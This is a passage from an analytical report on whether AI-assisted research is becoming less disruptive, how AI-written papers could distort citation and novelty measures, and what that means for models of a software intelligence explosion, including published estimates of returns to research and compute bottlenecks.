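The weakness probably comes from how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning works well for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer immediately. A choice of research direction may take years to prove right or wrong, so it provides hardly any training signal. Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to verify.

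*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the gap between benchmark results and real work using task length, meaning how long a person would need for the tasks a model can complete. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data on real work and 41 times those in Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation rather than the benchmarks. Task length is also at best a rough guide to novelty, because a model could be slow at messy real work but still have original ideas.

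### AI tools in the natural sciences

Studies of scientists who use AI as a tool have much larger samples. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. (This is a different Hao from the one whose team surveyed authors about their GPUs.)

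Hao, Xu and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. The advantage remained when the team compared scientists in similar early-career positions. As a group, however, the papers that used AI covered a narrower range of content. The team represented each paper's content as a list of 768 numbers, drew batches of papers, and calculated how wide a space each batch covered. The median batch of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less than the median batch of other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Scientists also engaged with one another 22% less in research that used AI.

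The study's preprint (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a likely reason. AI methods need data, so scientists apply them to problems with plentiful data, which tend to be established ones. Neither a topic's funding nor its earlier impact explained where scientists used AI.

The 4.63% gap is between AI papers and other papers, so it does not measure how far science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers are less than 1% of the literature. If scientists kept up their other work and added a small, tightly clustered set of AI papers, science as a whole would not cover less ground. Any set of papers that share a method may also look clustered, because their abstracts use the same vocabulary. A comparison with papers that share another technique, such as electron microscopy, would show how much of the gap is specific to AI.

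The evidence is also indirect for AI research itself. Hao, Xu and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics because those fields develop AI methods. Most of the papers they studied used older tools, such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories and cannot propose ideas. The results for language models agree with those for earlier tools but are preliminary. People chose the topics of nearly all these papers, so the narrowing reflects where scientists find AI useful, not what AI systems would choose to study. Lu and colleagues reported a similar narrowing within computer science, but the two studies are not fully independent because James Evans is an author of both.

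*The Philosopher's Stone for Science*, by Chen, Ho and colleagues, compared AI-related papers with others among 93 million publications from 2000 to 2021, including computer science. Novelty was 0.69 standard deviations higher for the typical AI-related paper, and 0.76 higher among the most novel tenth. The typical AI-related paper also had a disruption index 0.40 standard deviations higher, but the most disruptive AI-related papers did not score higher than the most disruptive other papers.

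Both results can hold because one concerns single papers and the other concerns groups. If 1,000 teams each apply deep learning to chest X-rays, every paper may combine sources that scientists seldom cite together, but the 1,000 papers will still span a narrow range of topics. The disruption result needs more caution because the data come from SciSciNet, the database in which missing reference lists had such a large effect, and because Chen, Ho and colleagues identified AI papers by keyword.

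### How AI-written papers would distort the measures

If AI systems produced very original work, the usual measures might not detect it. There is little evidence about the reference lists of AI-written papers, so their likely effect on the measures has to be inferred mostly from how the measures work.

If AI systems added mostly consolidating papers, the share of disruptive papers would fall, even if the number of disruptive papers rose.

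Reference lists written by AI systems could distort disruption scores more. Human authors often stop citing old work because they no longer think of it, but a program that searches the literature may cite a new method together with everything that led up to it.

Suppose 100 human papers cite a new method or its sources. AI systems then write 100 more papers on the subject, and 70 of them cite both the method and its sources. The table shows how the AI papers change the method's score.

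| | Human papers | AI-written papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite only the new method (n_f) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Cite the method and its sources (n_b) | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Cite only the sources (n_r) | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Disruption index | 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.20 |

The method's score changes from disruptive to consolidating, although human researchers use the method as they did before. Excluding the AI-written papers from the count would restore the score, if someone could identify them.

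AI-written papers would also score lower themselves if they had longer reference lists, because of citation inflation. In the earlier example of authors who choose references at random, increasing a paper's references from 40 to 80 would lower its score from about 0.019 to about 0.007. If many papers also rely on the same search tool, a few popular works will appear in most lists and lower scores further, as optimiser papers already do.

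If an AI system invents references, a database cannot match them to real works, so the recorded reference list is too short and the paper's disruption score may be too high. Novelty scores could also be too high, because a program can easily find and cite sources from distant fields without making real use of them.

Text-based measures would have their own faults. Many more AI-written papers would push more nouns past the fixed threshold that Lu and colleagues use to count ideas. If language models favour AI-written text, as the judges of research questions did, ratings like those Huang collected would rise as AI wrote more of the abstracts.

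The last problem is that some work is never published. When an AI system at a company finds a better training method, other systems there can adopt it the same day without anyone writing a paper. Companies face some pressure to let human researchers publish, because publishing helps their careers. AI systems don't have careers to advance, so companies may publish a smaller share of their discoveries as AI does more of the work.

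## What a decline would mean for intelligence-explosion arguments

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could build a better successor, which could build a better one still, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might not, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last. A fall in disruption seems directly relevant to that possibility, but forecasters' models have no obvious way to include it.

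### The feedback loop as an equation

Most recent models start from the idea production function, in which progress speeds up with research effort (R^λ) and slows down as technology advances (A^(−β)). The argument for an explosion then has four steps:

1. AI systems become able to do all the research that people do.
2. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort R is therefore proportional to the level of software A.
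3. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β).
4. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. The dividing line is r = λ/β = 1.

The loop needs no new chips, so forecasters call the result a software intelligence explosion.

The table works through two cases with λ = 0.6. In both, software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, the starting pace assumed by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

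| | β = 0.5, so r = 1.2 | β = 0.75, so r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 7% shorter | 11% longer |
| 1st doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 10th doubling | 2.4 months | 11.5 months |
| 20th doubling | 1.2 months | 32 months |
| All 20 doublings (a millionfold gain) | 4.2 years | 24 years |

At a steady pace, 20 doublings would take 7.5 years. An r of 1.2 therefore makes a large difference, but the acceleration is gentle. Progress takes about five years to become ten times as fast as at the start, and by then software is ten billion times more efficient. Software may well reach its limits before then.

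The table also leaves out the jump in research effort when AI systems take over from people. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They get this figure by dividing the 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) that the company's chips can generate each day by the 500,000 that a model uses to do a day of a researcher's work. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models.

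If λ is 0.6, a thousandfold jump in effort would make progress 63 times as fast. With r = 0.8, the 20 doublings would take less than five months instead of 24 years, although each would still take longer than the last. An r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration but allows a very large burst of progress.

The five-month figure can't be taken literally. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, object that the equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, when even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. Economists also developed the equation for economies that grow by a few percent a year.

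### Published estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that the feedback from automating AI research could outweigh diminishing returns. They based this on how quickly past research had improved AI software. Cunningham and colleagues read Eth and Davidson's estimates as showing that software ideas do get harder to find, so the acceleration would depend on AI systems adding to the research effort.

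The evidence on r is thin. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives most weight to its estimate of 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers record every test they run. The standard error is 0.15, so a true value of 1 is quite possible. Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The median was above 1 in all four fields, but each estimate used a single average growth rate, so Epoch AI could not check whether the equation fitted.

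Ho and Whitfill produced newer estimates, with research effort measured by publications in each field. The ranges below come from Chan and colleagues.

| Field | 90% range for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 |

The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. But when Ho and Whitfill instead measured effort by OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025, they got an r of about 0.96 for language models. Each year, efficiency roughly tripled while compute spending grew 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. Each measure of effort leaves out part of the field.

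Chan and colleagues average the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This estimate depends on the high λ. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas economists usually expect researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years and would require software to become a million times more efficient, rather than about 370 times.

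Chan and colleagues discuss several reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently its models run, but the estimates use training efficiency. The data also come from years when training compute grew quickly, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from scale. Conversely, the estimates could be too low because most leave out improvements made after pretraining. More capable AI researchers might also be worth far more than a larger number of mediocre ones.

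Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking how much a better model helps with research. They calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR also used, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. From engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimate that each point has actually raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. They think this figure has been rising, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

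### Whether chips would hold AI researchers back

Ideas have to be tested, and tests use chips. If AI systems supplied unlimited thinking while the number of chips stayed the same, a growing share of them might simply be waiting for results. Davidson sets out this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, using a formula that economists often apply to inputs that can only partly replace each other. With equal weights it is

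effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is −0.2 and labour grows without limit while compute stays fixed, the labour term shrinks to zero, leaving (½)^(−5). Effort can therefore rise at most 32-fold. Davidson's version gives a ceiling of about 30.

A 30-fold speed-up would still compress a year of progress into 12 days at first, but it would fade. If effort stayed at its ceiling and β were 0.5, the pace would fall back to its level before the speed-up after about a year, once software had become 900 times more efficient.

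Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion would require in each case:

- **Labour can easily replace compute.** The condition is r above 1, as before.
- **Labour can replace compute to a moderate degree.** The condition is that r multiplied by labour's share of research spending exceeds 1.
- **Labour can hardly replace compute.** Ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause an explosion.

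Whitfill and Wu used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate whether compute and labour can replace each other. If companies buy much more compute per employee when chips become cheap relative to wages, the two can probably replace each other. The elasticity of substitution measures this, and a value above 1 means that they replace each other easily. The basic model put it at 2.58. A second model, in which experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace compute at all.

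The second result is weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Their second model also adjusts for training compute, which then cancels out. The estimate of −0.10 therefore depends only on how headcounts moved with wages and chip prices, and gives no information about how many experiments the companies ran. Both models also use only 27 yearly observations.

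Ho and Whitfill consider the moderate case, estimating that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute and a third on labour. Their r for language models then falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, and all their other estimates of r also drop below 1.

One reply is that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If an improvement halves the compute needed for a test of a given size, the same chips can run twice as many tests as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs double, so the condition goes back to r above 1 even if neither input can replace the other. But this fails if researchers have to test ideas at close to the scale of the largest models. A company would then use the more efficient software to train a better model on the same chips, and a near-full-scale test would need as many chips as before.

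Barnett's estimates fall between these extremes, since the compute needed to develop a method has grown, but more slowly than the largest training runs. AI systems might also learn to predict large-scale results from ever smaller tests, which would further ease the limit. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Some models leave out this limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, covers only whether AI can replace human thinking, so its conditions for an explosion hold only if chips for training and experiments don't run short.

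### Where disruption could enter

None of these models includes the disruption index or any other measure of what kind of idea a researcher has. A 10% gain in efficiency counts the same whether it comes from a new network design or from cleaner training data. Disruption can therefore matter only indirectly, by changing λ or β or by making progress less smooth than the equation assumes.

Falling research productivity doesn't settle the matter either, since r can be well above 1 while productivity falls. A decline in disruption would weaken the argument only if it revealed something that past values of λ and β leave out.

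Opinions differ on whether it would. If refinements are enough to keep progress going, a decline leaves r unchanged. If it means that good ideas are being used up, r will fall as software improves. If major advances depend on new paradigms that arrive at irregular times, no single value of r describes what will happen. (The evidence that AI papers have become less disruptive at all is weak, as earlier sections found, so this is partly a question about what a future decline would mean.)

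### Small steps could be enough

Chan and colleagues, like Eth and Davidson, estimate r from total progress, whatever mix of large and small ideas produced it. On this view, a decline in disruption matters only if it slows total progress. It may not, because small gains multiply, and 25 improvements of 10% each make software almost 11 times more efficient. AI systems are also well suited to finding small gains, because they can test a change to the training code, see the result within hours and keep whatever works. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that Whitfill and Wu mention, found algorithmic advances that cut a language model's training time by 1%. About 69 gains of that size would halve it.

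If this view is right, research effort should improve efficiency about as much in periods with few disruptive papers as in periods with many. AI systems could also keep accelerating progress even if every paper they wrote were consolidating, which neither of the other views predicts.

Past estimates of r include the gains from the Transformer. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers produced about 72% of the efficiency gains they could explain, in logarithmic terms. That share is still close to 60% if refinements produced all the gains they couldn't explain. Removing that 60% would cut an r of 1.9 to about 0.8, since the research effort would be almost the same. These shares are extrapolated a long way from small models, but they suggest that refinements alone may not have been enough to keep r above 1.

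The last few years offer more evidence that small steps can drive progress. Much of the recent improvement in language models has come from reinforcement learning and better data, with the Transformer still in place. Whether the turn to reinforcement learning counts as a refinement or a break with the past is partly a matter of taste.

### If good ideas are being used up

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth in machine intelligence could keep accelerating for long. He argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, as in chess. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, earlier described a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

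In the equation, ideas getting harder to find means only that β is above zero. Thorstad's conclusion holds only if β is high enough to keep r below 1, or rises until r falls below 1. If β rose from 0.5 to 0.75 while λ stayed at 0.6, the loop in the table would accelerate at first and then slow down. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because software will run into physical and computational limits. The disagreement is about how much progress happens before then.

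A fall in disruption could be an early sign that the field is running out of ideas, if it uses up its chances to break with the past before it runs out of refinements. Lu and colleagues describe something similar when they argue that the ideas from each breakthrough run out faster than those from the last, although their data show AI still gaining more new terms than the rest of computer science. If ideas are running out, estimates of r should drift down from one period to the next without recovering, and refinements should become scarcer along with breakthroughs. If small steps are enough to sustain progress, r should hold steady. If progress depends on new paradigms, r should recover whenever one arrives.

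Existing data are a poor test of whether r has fallen, because the estimates for different periods use different methods. Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than older ones, so they show no sign that ideas are running out, but research effort has also grown quickly. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace has the same limitation, because AI systems and extra compute could speed up research even while ideas became harder to find.

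The evidence from chess also depends on the unit of measurement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) points out that Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. Each 100-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning against a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so a program that gains 100 points a year is improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds. Any claim that intelligence has diminishing returns has the same problem, because intelligence has no agreed unit.

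### Waiting for the next paradigm

Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher, gives a different reason for doubt in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. The post responds to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems make research many times faster within a few years. Lambert expects AI to be good at improving clear metrics, such as how well a model predicts text or how efficiently it uses its chips. These gains matter, but Lambert thinks they would never have led anyone to attempt something like GPT-3. Decisions like that come from examining data, building intuitions and risking a large training run on a hunch. Nobody knows which paradigm will follow today's reasoning models, and Lambert doubts that models trained on known tasks will find it.

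Cunningham and colleagues show how this could stop a feedback loop that had already begun. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no compute, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, and less with network designs, which take a lot of compute to test.

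Ord reaches a related conclusion from the timing of the loop. A better AI researcher has to exist before it can contribute, so software improvements don't feed back continuously, although the equation assumes they do. Ord calls the time for one pass through the loop the generation time. In the table, the 20th doubling at r = 1.2 takes 1.2 months, but a frontier training run can take three months or more. Companies can shorten the loop by improving an existing model without retraining it, though nobody knows by how much.

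The equation gives infinite progress in a finite time whenever r is above 1. Ord proves that this can't happen unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, and thinks it almost certainly won't. Growth is more likely to accelerate until the generation time is as short as it can get, continue at a fast but steady rate, and then level off. It might level off at the limit of the current paradigm, since even the best possible neural network could be far less capable than some other design using the same compute.

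Ord's argument is about how long it takes to build a new system, while Lambert's is about who will think of it. Both imply that progress should come in jumps and plateaus, and that estimates of r should depend heavily on which years they cover. Many AI researchers working at once could exhaust the current approach within months and then make little progress until someone found the next one. They could also find it themselves, in which case growth would restart abruptly. There would be no such recovery if ideas ran out gradually, and no such plateau if progress came in small steps.

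If AI research becomes less disruptive as compute grows, how well AI systems find new directions matters more than how many of them a company can run. The evidence is weakest for that ability. Experts found that many research questions proposed by AI stayed close to a single earlier paper, although stronger models now exist than the ones tested.

The evidence since 2025 is mixed on Lambert's prediction of a great deal of progress without an obvious acceleration. METR estimates an acceleration at Anthropic, but the estimate covers well-specified tasks, where Lambert expected AI to do well. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. It is unclear from this figure whether that work included choosing what to study.

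Lambert also suggested watching how companies use their chips. If AI research sped up further AI research, a company should put as much compute as it could into research, even if that left less for serving customers. A shift of compute toward serving customers would suggest that the companies don't expect an intelligence explosion, although they also need revenue to buy the chips.

If new paradigms determine how fast AI advances, a falling share of disruptive papers would be normal between them and would be little help in predicting when the next one will come. The index would also give no useful warning, because a complete score requires five years of citations.
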